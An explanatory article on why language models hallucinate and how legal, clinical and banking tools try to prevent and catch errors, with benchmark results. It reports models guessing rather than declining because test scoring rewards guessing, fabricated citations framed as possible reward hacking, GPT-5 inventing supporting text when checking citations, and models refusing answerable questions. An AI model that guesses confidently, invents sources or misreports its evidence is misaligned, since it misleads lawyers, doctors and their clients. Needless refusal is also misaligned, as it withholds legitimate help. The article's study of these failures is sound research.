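Base models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them one at a time. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate on arbitrary facts like these is at least roughly the share of training examples that state a fact found in no other example. If that share is 20% for birthdays, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

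The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of observations seen only once. If many facts in a sample appear once, many others probably do not appear at all, and a calibrated model will fill those gaps with plausible guesses. With s for the share of single appearances, N for the number of training examples and K for the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, the full bound is

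err ≥ s − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. With a billion examples, s = 20% and K = 364, the guaranteed error rate is about 19%, less δ. With only a million examples it falls below 8%, so the bound has force only for very large training sets.

A famous Supreme Court decision appears many times in the training text, as do the names of national capitals, which models seldom get wrong. An obscure trial court ruling may appear once, and a patient's chart or a private loan agreement should not appear at all. Base models are therefore likely to be least reliable on the details professionals need most.

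Single appearances in the training data do not explain every invented citation. Models have often invented references even though publications usually appear many times, in reference lists and on authors' web pages. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does.

### How grading rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to reduce false statements. They choose between versions by their scores on standard tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess can raise a model's score but can't lower it. A model that guesses someone's birthday at random, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave little.

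Two OpenAI models from 2025 show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini comes first, although it made almost four times as many errors. If each correct answer earns one point and each error loses one, o4-mini scores −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5, both below the zero that a program would score by declining every question.

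Access to a search engine does not change this incentive, since a model that searches and finds nothing still scores better by guessing.

### The confidence-target rule

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the cost of an error in the question itself. The model gets 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If its answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

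p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering raises the expected score only when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, where p is the probability of being right. The penalty for an error is 1 point at t = 0.5, 9 points at t = 0.9 and 99 points at t = 0.99.

For a given profession, the penalty can be read as the ratio L of the cost of a wrong answer to the benefit of a right one, both compared with handing the question to a person. The tool should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds t = L/(1 + L). In the earlier example, a serious error cost the firm $50,000 and the tool saved $300 of drafting time, so L is about 167 and the threshold is 99.4%. For trivial errors, which cost $100, L is one third and the threshold is 25%. A firm that uses a single threshold for both kinds of work will set it far too high or too low for at least one of them.

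Expensive human review lowers this threshold only slightly. With the $250 check that catches 90% of errors, a wrong answer costs about $5,200 on average instead of $50,000. But a right answer now saves only $50, so the threshold is still about 99%.

### Trading errors for coverage

Suppose a tool receives 1,000 questions. It can answer 600 of them with a 99.5% chance of being right, 250 with a 90% chance and 150 with a 50% chance. The expected errors are 3, 25 and 75.

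| Questions the tool answers | Coverage | Expected errors | Errors per 100 answers | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100% | 103 | 10.3 | 0 |
| Those at 90% or better | 85% | 28 | 3.3 | 150 |
| Those at 99.5% | 60% | 3 | 0.5 | 400 |

Declining the 150 hardest questions avoids 75 errors and gives up 75 right answers, which is worthwhile in any field where an error does more harm than a right answer does good. Declining the next 250 avoids only 25 errors and gives up 225 right answers, or nine for each error avoided. That is worthwhile only if an error does more than nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, and nine is also the penalty at t = 0.9. Lawyers filing briefs would probably accept that trade, but a bank employee sorting routine internal emails probably would not.

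People also make errors on the 400 questions sent to them. If they get 2% wrong, they add 8 errors to the tool's 3. If they were wrong on more than 10% of the middle group, sending that group to them would increase the number of errors.

### When the confidence is wrong

All of this assumes that the tool's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it rates at 90% are right. Suppose the 600 answers rated at 99.5% are right only 95% of the time. The tool still answers 600 questions and declines 400, but it now makes 30 errors instead of 3, and users can't see the difference in its output. A few badly misjudged questions can do similar damage. If the tool rated its answers to 40 of the 150 hardest questions at 99.5%, it would answer 640 questions and get about 23 wrong.

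A buyer could fairly easily spot a tool that is only 95% accurate, since checking 100 answers would turn up about five errors. Telling a 99.5% accurate tool from a 99% accurate one takes well over a thousand checked answers, even though the second makes twice as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues warn that further training may also worsen a model's calibration, meaning how closely its probabilities match how often it is right. They reprint OpenAI charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards preferred outputs.

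In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the SimpleQA questions along with the scoring rule, to test whether the models would adjust to it. The models declined more often as the confidence threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four still scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. Newer models have since replaced all four, but the result is a reason not to rely on an instruction such as "answer only if you are 90% sure".

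A tool that declines doubtful questions is consistent with the theorem about base models. The theorem applies to models whose probabilities match their training text, while the tool needs confidence that matches how often its answers are right. When the tool withholds doubtful answers, its probabilities no longer match the text, and the theorem's lower bound on errors falls as this mismatch, δ, grows.

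### Teaching a model to decline

In the same experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method in which each model answered a question twice, judged whether the answers agreed, and declined if they did not. With no scoring rule in the question, Gemini 3 Pro's right answers fell from 71% to 61% of all questions, and its wrong answers, by subtraction from the published scores, fell from about 28% to 9%. GPT-5 went from 49% right and 44% wrong to 42% right and 14% wrong. Accuracy fell for both models, but most professionals would prefer either model with this method to the same model without it.

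Researchers have also trained models to decline to answer. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) had two small models answer each training question ten times and grouped the answers by meaning. They rewarded a model for marking an answer "sure" if at least five of the ten agreed with it, and "unsure" otherwise. They also rewarded correct answers, because a model could otherwise earn points by repeating the same mistake.

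An and Xu trained on one set of questions and tested on others, counting "unsure" as declining. On general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, their method lowered the share that Meta's Llama 3 8B answered correctly from 68.4% to 61.7%. Under R-Tuning, an earlier method that trains the model on questions it got right and wrong, the share fell to 26.3%. On science questions, the same model's share of correct answers fell by about 13 points under An and Xu's method. The models tested have 7 or 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the largest models, so the exact figures may not apply to the models in professional tools.

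Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined the internal workings of ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model produced its first word, they compared its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin something like "I don't know". In pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the difference between these tendencies correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time. But the tendency to answer was still the stronger one for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

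Nguyen and colleagues found that the decision whether to answer depended on a median of about 5% of each model's components. Components in the earlier layers made an answer more likely, and later ones made it less likely, but often not by enough. A small add-on program that used those components chose correctly between answering and declining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did alone, and it cut needless refusals by a factor of 2.5. To use this method, a vendor would need access to the model's internal activity, which companies that sell a model only as an online service do not normally give.

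A vendor without that access can add a gate that blocks answers with low scores. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, scored each answer by whether repeated answers agreed, whether it survived rewording the question, and how many of its words appeared in the supplied text. On 50 test items with three older OpenAI models, the gate and an instruction to decline when evidence was insufficient together cut the hallucination rate from 30–50% to 0–4%. For the two stronger models, the instruction alone reached 0%, but it also made each model decline one of the ten answerable questions.

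When two supplied sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini picked one and repeated it consistently, and the gate by itself let through 70% of those answers. It failed because agreement between answers does not show that they are true. The percentages are rough, since there were ten items of each type. The same failure could occur in professional work, for example when a patient's chart has two different medication lists.

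### How often leading models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of what a model can recall and whether it declines when it does not know the answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test with 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and business. The version in use in autumn 2026 has 3,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis removed ones that had become too easy. The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get fully right, including those it declined.

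Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. At maximum effort, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% in September, according to Artificial Analysis, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra had 59% in November, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, since one that declined every question would score 0%. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. That implies a hallucination rate of nearly 70%, higher than either Astra model's. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got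 about 59% right and 5% wrong.

Fable 5.1 is better than Carbon only if the penalty for an error is less than about half the credit for a right answer. Above that, Carbon is better, but once the penalty exceeds about 13 times the credit, declining every question would score higher than Carbon does. At the 99-point penalty for t = 0.99, neither model would be worth using from memory alone on questions this hard. These scores do not predict how the models would perform if given the right documents.

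Kalai and colleagues' complaint about grading applies only partly here, because Artificial Analysis gives credit for not guessing. But according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the overall index and avoiding false answers for 5%, so a developer who wants to rank higher still has more to gain from right answers.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

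Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, conclude that a language model free of hallucination is mathematically impossible. Their central proof lists all models and pairs each with a different question. It then defines the correct answer to each question to be different from the paired model's output, so every model on the list is wrong at least once.

The proof is valid, but it has little bearing on a legal or medical tool. It shows that for any list of models, one can construct a set of facts on which they all fail, but these need not be the facts in a court register or a patient's chart. It also counts any output that differs from the constructed truth as a hallucination, so a model that answered "I don't know" would fail without having stated anything false.

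Mohsin and colleagues also use the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this for every program. Any model forced to say yes or no must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only a finite number, a programmer could add a table of corrections and so solve the problem. A model that may decline to answer is not forced into those errors.

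They also argue that a finite model cannot store an unlimited number of unrelated facts, so it will get some wrong if it answers from memory. This limit is real, and it resembles the result about facts that appear once. A tool that looks up a loan agreement does not need to have memorised it, though it can still retrieve the wrong document or misread the right one.

In OpenAI's summary of their paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. Their simple example is a program with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, which outputs "I don't know" to everything else and so never hallucinates. They are right that false statements are avoidable, but this program can answer very few questions.

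Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, shows that this loss of coverage is sometimes unavoidable too. No program can say yes to every statement that a standard formal theory of arithmetic can prove and no to every statement it can disprove, because logicians have proved that no algorithm can separate these two sets. A program that is never wrong must therefore decline some questions that do have answers. Imamura's result does not establish how many, and it does not apply to simpler domains where an algorithm can settle every question.

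A program can check whether a case is in a court database, or a sentence is in a loan agreement, by searching the whole database or document, so these are among those simpler questions. It is much harder to determine by search whether the case supports a lawyer's argument. A tool that had to be right every time would decline many questions of that kind, which are often the ones lawyers most want help with.

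## How vertical tools are built to prevent and catch errors

Vertical tools can answer more questions safely than a language model alone because they give the model documents to work from and then check what it writes. Most legal tools follow roughly the same steps, and each step removes only some errors.

Suppose a lawyer asks: "My client signed a non-compete with an Illinois software company in 2020. She got nothing for it except the job, and she resigned after 14 months. Can the company enforce it?" The company probably can't, at least in state court. In *Fifield v. Premier Dealer Services* (2013), an Illinois appeals court held that a job alone makes such a promise binding only if the job lasts at least two years, even when the employee resigns. Several federal judges in Illinois have declined to follow that rule. An Illinois statute also voids a non-compete if the employee did not get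 14 days to review it, but it covers only agreements signed after it took effect in January 2022. A good answer would rely on *Fifield*, mention the federal judges' disagreement and leave out the 14-day rule.

### From the question to the search

The tool first restricts the search, in this case to Illinois law. This excludes California law, which bans almost all non-competes. The tool can also exclude the open web. According to Ju's *Redline comparison for AI legal research at small US law firms*, a Thomson Reuters guide, the research function of the company's CoCounsel assistant always works from Westlaw and from Practical Law, its library of practice guides.

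Restricting by subject also helps. *The 3rd Place Solution of CCIR CUP 2025* (2025) describes a contest entry for legal question answering that used a filter to remove, on average, 73% of the irrelevant legal codes. The filter raised the system's overall score slightly, from 35.57 to 36.89. Neither restriction removes the 2022 statute, because it is Illinois law on the right subject.

Next, the software rewrites the question in legal terms. "Nothing for it except the job" becomes "adequate consideration" and "continued employment", the phrases judges use. Thomson Reuters' *What is Deep Research?* describes how CoCounsel, at this step, identifies the legal concepts, plans several searches and chooses which Westlaw tools to use. Users can review the plan before it runs (LawNext, 2025). A lawyer could notice at this point that the plan ignores the date of the agreement.

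*CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) tested how the wording of a question affects legal search. A language model wrote 532 research questions about Canadian case law, some phrased as a lawyer would ask them and some as a member of the public would. The experts who answered them were law students and a paralegal. Basic search methods always did better on the questions phrased as a lawyer would ask them. The gap in ranking quality narrowed when the software drafted an answer and searched again using the draft, probably because the draft contained legal vocabulary that the question lacked.

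Rewriting a question does not correct a false assumption in it. If the lawyer had added "since she resigned, the two-year rule doesn't help her", the software might have searched for support for that mistake, although the court in *Fifield* rejected it. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight combinations of search method and language model on 142 questions, written by legal experts, about EU data protection law and a national civil code. Questions with false premises produced high rates of hallucination. CoCounsel asks the user to clarify ambiguous questions, according to Thomson Reuters' *What true deep research looks like*, but a false premise stated confidently may not look ambiguous.

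### Finding the right passages

The software then searches the collection for relevant passages. Keyword search looks for passages that contain words from the question. Embedding search converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and looks for passages whose numbers are close to the question's. Many tools add a reranker, a model that compares the question with each passage found and puts the most relevant first.

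Passages on the right topic can still be useless. One question in Zhao and colleagues' test was about a former partner who kept entering the questioner's home uninvited, and two of the systems returned a murder case in which the police had entered the accused's home. For the non-compete question, a similar mistake would be returning cases about people who sold a business and promised not to compete with the buyer, since courts apply looser rules to those promises.

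Even the best setup in that study found only 46% of the documents used in the experts' answers within its first ten results, compared with 19% for keyword search. The experts' answers did not use every relevant case. For 30 of the questions, experts judged the search results, and the researchers added the relevant cases to the list of documents to find. Ranking scores then rose, but the share of listed documents found in the first ten results fell for most systems.

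To test how much retrieval matters, *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) paired each of three embedding models, which handle retrieval, with each of two language models and asked 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Average correctness ranged from 74% to 94% across the embedding models, but only from 80.7% to 82.3% across the language models. Hallucinations rose from 4% of answers with the best embedding model to 13% with the worst, which suggests that the language models invented information when retrieval didn't supply it.

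Butler and Butler work for Isaacus, which sells the embedding model that won. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the same model did slightly worse than general-purpose ones, so its large lead may not carry over to other collections. But their results also show that retrieval matters. When they gave language models the right documents, 58–63% of the models' claims matched the experts' answers, compared with 42–49% with real search results.

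The best search method can also depend on the language model. In Das and colleagues' tests on data protection law, GPT-5 gave an answer with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim 20% of the time with keyword search and 36% of the time with embedding search. GPT-4 did so 31% of the time with keyword search and 20% with embedding search. A vendor that switches to a newer language model therefore needs to test the whole system again.

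### Drafting from sources

The language model now writes an answer, with instructions to use only the retrieved passages. This prevents many errors that come from answering from memory, but the model can still misread the passages or claim more than they support. When Zhao and colleagues gave three models the right documents, 20–25% of the models' claims had no support in those documents. They examined 25 of the best model's unsupported claims and found that about 58% were real hallucinations, including misapplied legal tests and details of one case presented as general law. The rest were mostly harmless context or conclusions. This implies that roughly 12% of all the best model's claims were hallucinations. The three models were small or built for speed, so stronger ones would probably do better.

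In the non-compete answer, the most likely drafting error is the sentence "The agreement is void because the company did not give her 14 days to review it." The statute is real and contains a 14-day rule, but that rule does not apply to an agreement from 2020.

The tool then attaches a source to each claim. In *If You Can't Verify It, You Can't Sign It*, Colbert (2026), who runs the litigation side of CoCounsel, describes a "citation ledger" in the product that records every source the software uses and confirms that the software processed the source rather than merely citing it. A ledger like this should prevent citations to cases the software never opened, but a model can still misstate a case it has opened.

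Links don't always make checking quick. The experts in Zhao and colleagues' study needed two to three hours to write answers to eight questions. They later took more than an hour per question to judge the documents the systems had retrieved, although the researchers had expected checking to be faster than the original research. The experts were judging the output of three methods at once, so checking a single answer should take less time.

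### Does the case exist, and is it still good law?

Software can catch most invented cases by extracting each citation from a draft and looking it up in a database. LexisNexis added such a check, Shepard's Verify, in May 2026, and LawNext (2026) pointed out that the company describes it as confirming only that an authority "exists and is retrievable". A source can exist without supporting the sentence that cites it. For example, the link to the Illinois statute would work even though the sentence about the 14 days is wrong.

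LexisNexis (2025) lists harder cases, such as a real citation with a false account of the decision, or a real decision with an invented quotation. Filevine, a rival, released a checker in September 2026 that looks for altered quotations and mischaracterised authority as well as fake citations, according to Legaltech Monitor (2026).

A citation lookup can confirm only sources that its database covers. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of references written by language models, automatic lookup agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it could not distinguish nonexistent sources from ones missing from its databases. The large legal databases cover American case law much more completely, so a lookup in them should wrongly flag fewer real cases, though perhaps not for unpublished or very recent decisions.

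The tool also has to check whether later courts have overruled or criticised the case. Services called citators record this. Westlaw's citator, KeyCite, gives a case a red flag if at least one of its points is no longer good law and a yellow flag for less serious negative treatment. LexisNexis's "At Risk" signal marks a case that relied on another decision a court later overruled. A citator should show that some federal judges have declined to follow *Fifield*, which the lawyer needs to know if the company could sue in federal court.

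Editors do much of this work, and language models do not yet seem able to replace them. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested how well four models could classify later decisions' treatment of 239 precedents. The best result was 79.1% on five broad categories and 67.7% on finer ones. The model that did best on the broad categories missed 30% of the precedents that a court had invalidated, which would be a serious failure in a citator. In *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025), models that processed long opinions sometimes named a case the court had only mentioned, or one that did not appear in the opinion. Demir and Canbaz also cite earlier comparisons in which commercial, human-edited citators missed or mislabelled a substantial share of negative treatment.

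### Does the source support the claim?

A tool can ask a second model whether the cited passage supports the claim. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested this on real citations from court opinions and lawyers' briefs. He replaced some with a citation to a different case and changed only the page number in others, so that they pointed to the wrong passage in the right case.

The fourteen model setups he tested caught 93–100% of citations to an unrelated case, but only 37–61% of citations to the wrong page in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. The models tended to accept a wrong page because it was on a similar subject. For about two-thirds of the wrong pages that GPT-5 missed, its explanation also cited supporting text that was not on the page. For example, it approved a page about competition between Atlantic City casinos as the source of a quotation about judging statements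 in context, and cited words that the page did not contain.

In 92% of the cases where GPT-5 failed to notice that a direct quotation was cited to the wrong page, the quoted words did not appear on that page. An ordinary text search would have caught most of these errors, so a tool should not use a language model to check exact quotations.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt that told the model to check the page itself. These are the results for four of the setups on briefs:

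| Model | Wrong pages caught | False alarms | Wrong pages caught, strict prompt | False alarms, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.0% | 5.4% | 77.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 11.9% | 89.2% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 82.0% | 14.4% | 89.0% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.8% | 52.0% | 93.0% | 71.7% |

In a brief with 40 citations, two of them to the wrong page, GPT-5.4 with the strict prompt would flag about ten citations, including eight that are correct. Checking only those ten is much less work than checking all 40, but the lawyer would have about a one-in-five chance of missing at least one of the two errors. Newer models have replaced all of these models and may do better.

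Vendors sometimes use a different company's model as the checker, hoping it will catch errors that the first model misses. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared same-model and cross-model reviews of AI-written documents. Same-model reviews produced 374 correct findings and 1,106 false alarms (25% correct), while cross-model reviews produced 771 and 1,988 (28% correct). The reviewing models labelled more than half of the cross-model false alarms "critical" or "major", so a user could not safely save time by looking only at findings with those labels.

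Checkers also disagree with each other. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five checkers on the same AI-written research summaries. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, so a vendor could report either figure for the same product, depending on the checker it used. The gap arose mostly because the strict checkers rejected good citations.

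Goo and colleagues propose setting the checker's threshold using errors that people have already labelled. Suppose experts collect n unsupported citations and the checker gives each one a score, where a low score means weak support. To catch at least a share 1 − α of future errors, the tool ranks these scores from lowest to highest and flags every new citation that scores no higher than number

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

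With 99 labelled errors and a target of 95%, k is 95. The guarantee holds for any checker if new errors resemble the labelled ones, but a bad checker will meet it by flagging many correct citations.

The method needs many more labelled errors as the target approaches 100%, because k cannot be larger than n. Guaranteeing a 99% catch rate takes at least 99 labelled errors, and 99.9% takes at least 999. If 1% of a tool's citations are unsupported, experts would have to read about 100,000 citations to find 999 errors. A vendor could plant artificial errors instead, but the guarantee would then depend on real errors being no harder to catch than the planted ones.

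None of these methods would reliably catch the mistake about the 14 days. A checker that compares the claim with only the sentence about the review period will find that they match. To catch the error, the checker also needs the date the law took effect and the date of the agreement.

### Answering, warning or declining

After its checks, the tool can keep a claim, repair it, attach a warning, remove it or decline to answer. Goo and colleagues' system first looks for another retrieved passage that does support the claim, and flags the claim for a person to review if it finds none. According to Colbert, CoCounsel's Verify function shows each assertion next to the relevant source passages and leaves the judgment to the lawyer.

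Automatically deleting flagged claims can remove correct information. If the software removed the sentence about the federal judges because of a false alarm, the rest of the non-compete answer would be accurate and well supported, but the lawyer might still advise the client badly. A visible warning is usually safer than deletion for a claim that might matter.

The makers do not present any of these safeguards as a replacement for the lawyer's own check. LexisNexis' *Fact-checking AI*, a guide for British lawyers, says the company's tool "does not remove the need for fact-checking".

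### Clinical notes and prescriptions

An ambient scribe's main source is the transcript of the visit. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* describes how the company's scribe checks a draft note against that transcript. One model assesses whether the transcript or the patient's record supports each claim. When it flags a claim as unsupported, another system corrects the claim, deletes it or dismisses the flag as a false alarm. The doctor then reviews the note and can open the evidence behind each part.

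In Abridge's example, a patient says he takes Prozac, then corrects himself and says Lexapro. The draft note lists Prozac, and the check corrects it. A simple search for the word "Prozac" in the transcript would have found a match and let the error through.

Whether a conversation supports a claim in a medical note is sometimes a matter of judgment. If a doctor discusses metformin and a blood sugar test, mentioning diabetes in the note is a reasonable inference even if nobody used the word. Abridge therefore sorts claims into five levels, from directly supported to contradicted, and separately rates the severity of unsupported ones.

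Abridge says its detector caught 97% of unsupported claims on an internal test, compared with 82% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The company built both the detector and the test, GPT-4o is now an old model, and Abridge does not give a false alarm rate with the comparison. The check also depends on an accurate transcript. If the speech recognition software turns "fifteen milligrams" into "fifty", the note and the transcript will match, and the linked evidence will appear to confirm the error.

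Tools that answer clinical questions often search a curated collection of journals and treatment guidelines instead of the whole web. This keeps out unreliable websites and makes it easier to remove withdrawn studies. But a tool can still cite a good study that doesn't fit the question, as in the earlier example of a trial of adults cited for a child's dose.

Fixed rules are better suited to checking allergies, doses and drug interactions. Prescribing software can compare an order for amoxicillin with the patient's allergy list and issue a warning if the list includes penicillin. The same input always gives the same result. However, if a scribe has wrongly recorded "no known drug allergies" and that entry reaches the list, the software won't issue a warning. Warnings also have to be accurate enough that doctors don't see many irrelevant ones and start to dismiss them all, as people tend to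 do.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes a system in which fixed rules check whatever a program can decide exactly and model-based methods check the free text, where greater accuracy takes more time. In a clinical note, for example, a rule could confirm that a dose is within its limits, while a model would have to judge whether "the patient is coping well" is a fair summary of the conversation.

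### Figures, wording and permissions in banking

A bank can reduce calculation errors by having the language model select the inputs and ordinary code do the arithmetic. If a borrower earns $1.3 million a year before debt payments of $1 million, the code will always give a coverage ratio of 1.3. But it will give the same ratio if the $1.3 million is last year's earnings, selected by mistake, so a person or another program has to check the inputs too.

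*VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2025) tested a system that answers questions about company filings. With search and reranking alone, 52.4% of its answers were correct. This rose to 94.7% when the model could also use a calculator, run code and search the web, and had a set of accounting rules in its instructions. The rules accounted for 4.3 points of the gain, though they only guide the model and cannot block a wrong answer. The other 38 points came from several changes at once, so the test does not show how much the calculator and code contributed. Both researchers work at Amazon Web Services, which sells the rule-writing technology they used.

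*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) describes a checker for financial calculations that uses the machine-readable labels American public companies attach to the figures in their filings. To check a model's answer for Apple's total operating expenses in 2025, for example, it finds the labelled figures for research and development ($34,550 million) and for selling, general and administrative costs ($27,601 million), confirms the year and units, and takes the formula from the filing. It then tests the answer with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of equations can all be true together. The correct total is $62,151 million, so the solver would reject an answer of $57,467 million, which is the 2024 figure. When the checker cannot find a required figure or an authorised formula, it abstains.

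In one comparison on 600 questions, a model acting as judge approved 166 right answers and 87 wrong ones, while VeriFin approved 304 right answers and no wrong ones. In another test, VeriFin again approved none of the 92 wrong answers it checked, but about 8% of its decisions were rejections of right answers. Zero out of 92 is still compatible with a true rate of approving wrong answers of up to about 3% (0.968^92 ≈ 0.05).

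The test somewhat favoured VeriFin, because Hall and colleagues built the 600 questions from the same kind of formulas in company filings that the checker looks up. VeriFin also approved no wrong answers on questions from two existing test sets, though the researchers selected numerical questions that suited it. A private loan agreement lacks the labels that company filings have, so a bank would have to extract the figures and the covenant's definition itself, and could get either wrong before the solver starts.

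The same limitation applies to formal checks of legal or policy text. The solver's logic is exact, but a language model usually has to translate the text into rules first. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) found that the reliability of this translation depends heavily on the prompt. If the model translates "within 30 days of notice" as "within 30 days of default", the solver will enforce the wrong deadline.

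Banks can limit what a model may write to customers. When a customer asks about an overdraft fee, for example, the model can select a paragraph that the compliance department has approved, and a database can fill in the amount. The model then cannot invent a fee or a promise, though it can still choose the wrong paragraph.

Permission limits reduce the harm from errors that remain. An assistant might be allowed to read an account and prepare a payment but not to send it. If the payment system enforces that limit, a false statement by the model cannot override it. Logs of the kind FINRA suggests help a bank find other customers who received the same error, though they do not prevent the first one. For a tool like this, the logs should also record the documents retrieved, the results of the checks and any changes an employee made. The published tests described here used numerical questions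 about company filings and did not measure how well approved wording, permissions or logs prevent errors in a bank.

### Would a stronger general-purpose model be enough?

A common objection to vertical tools is that the best general-purpose models can now do most of these steps on their own. They can plan a search, search again when the first results are poor, work through long documents and calculate with code. Vertical products often run on the same models. Ju acknowledges that CoCounsel uses models such as Claude, and that Claude users can reach Westlaw's research function through a connector. Elaborate instructions that a vendor wrote for an older model may add little to a newer one.

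Thomson Reuters replies that general-purpose models lack its sources, and having those sources is a real advantage. Demir and Canbaz could get the full text of only 239 of the 329 court decisions they looked for in CourtListener, a large free database. No public search engine covers patients' charts, loan files or Westlaw's editorial notes. But once a connector gives a general-purpose model access to them, the advantage comes from owning the documents rather than from the vertical tool's design.

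A legal tool's system for tracking changes in the law is harder to replace. Johnston notes that a company can update a search database far more often than it can retrain a model. Thomson Reuters says that KeyCite shows an appeal or reversal within 24 hours of the new opinion loading into Westlaw. A general-purpose model with web search can also find recent decisions, but it may have no reliable way to check that it has found every later decision that matters. Someone has to maintain a list of those decisions, and editors still seem necessary for this because models make mistakes when they classify precedents.

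Audit trails are partly a matter of configuration, since companies that sell general-purpose models can also keep logs and restrict access. Even with a better model, a hospital or bank still has to connect those logs to its own records and decide who may see them. It can do that work itself or buy it from a vertical vendor.

Ju's comparison lists product features but gives no error rates, so it cannot show that CoCounsel is more accurate than a general-purpose model with the same access. Butler and Butler's results offer some support for vertical tools, since changing the retrieval component mattered far more than changing the language model. But the two language models they tested were about equally strong, and each used a basic one-step search. A much stronger model that could keep searching might find some of the documents a poor first search missed.

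## Tests of the tools on fixed questions and cases

Vendors describe their safeguards in detail but publish few error rates. Outside researchers have tried to measure those rates by giving the tools fixed questions or recorded consultations and grading the results. These tests show how often a tool makes errors before anyone reviews its work. In law and medicine the rates are far above zero, although they depend heavily on which questions are chosen and how strict the grader is. In banking, there are few tests other than those on public companies' filings.

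### The 2024 test of Lexis and Westlaw

The best-known legal test is *Hallucination-Free?*, by researchers at Stanford and Yale. Its results are out of date because the vendors have since changed the products. The researchers publicly registered their 202 questions on 22 March 2024, before testing, so they could not later pick the ones that made a product look good or bad. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar exam practice books. Seventy depended on place or time, such as points on which federal appeals courts disagree. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One of these 22 asked for a case in which someone walking past solar panels committed theft by blocking the sun.

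The researchers pasted each question into LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, the second of which searches only the company's practice guides. They also put the questions to GPT-4 without search. They graded every answer by hand. An answer was accurate if it was correct and cited sources that supported it, incomplete if it was a refusal or was correct but had no citations, and hallucinated if it was false or cited sources that did not support it. A person who had seen only the written grading rules regraded 48 answers and agreed with the first grade 85% of the time.

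| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | 175 words |

GPT-4 hallucinated on about 43% of the questions. The legal tools hallucinated less often, but none had a rate close to zero. With 202 questions, each rate has a margin of error of five to seven percentage points.

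Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate only because it gave no complete answer to most questions. Almost half of its complete answers were hallucinated (17 out of 38), compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's (17 out of 82).

Westlaw's longer answers gave it more chances to be wrong. If Lexis+ AI made errors at a constant rate per word, stretching its answers from 219 to 350 words would raise its hallucination rate from 17% to

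1 − 0.83^(350/219) ≈ 26%.
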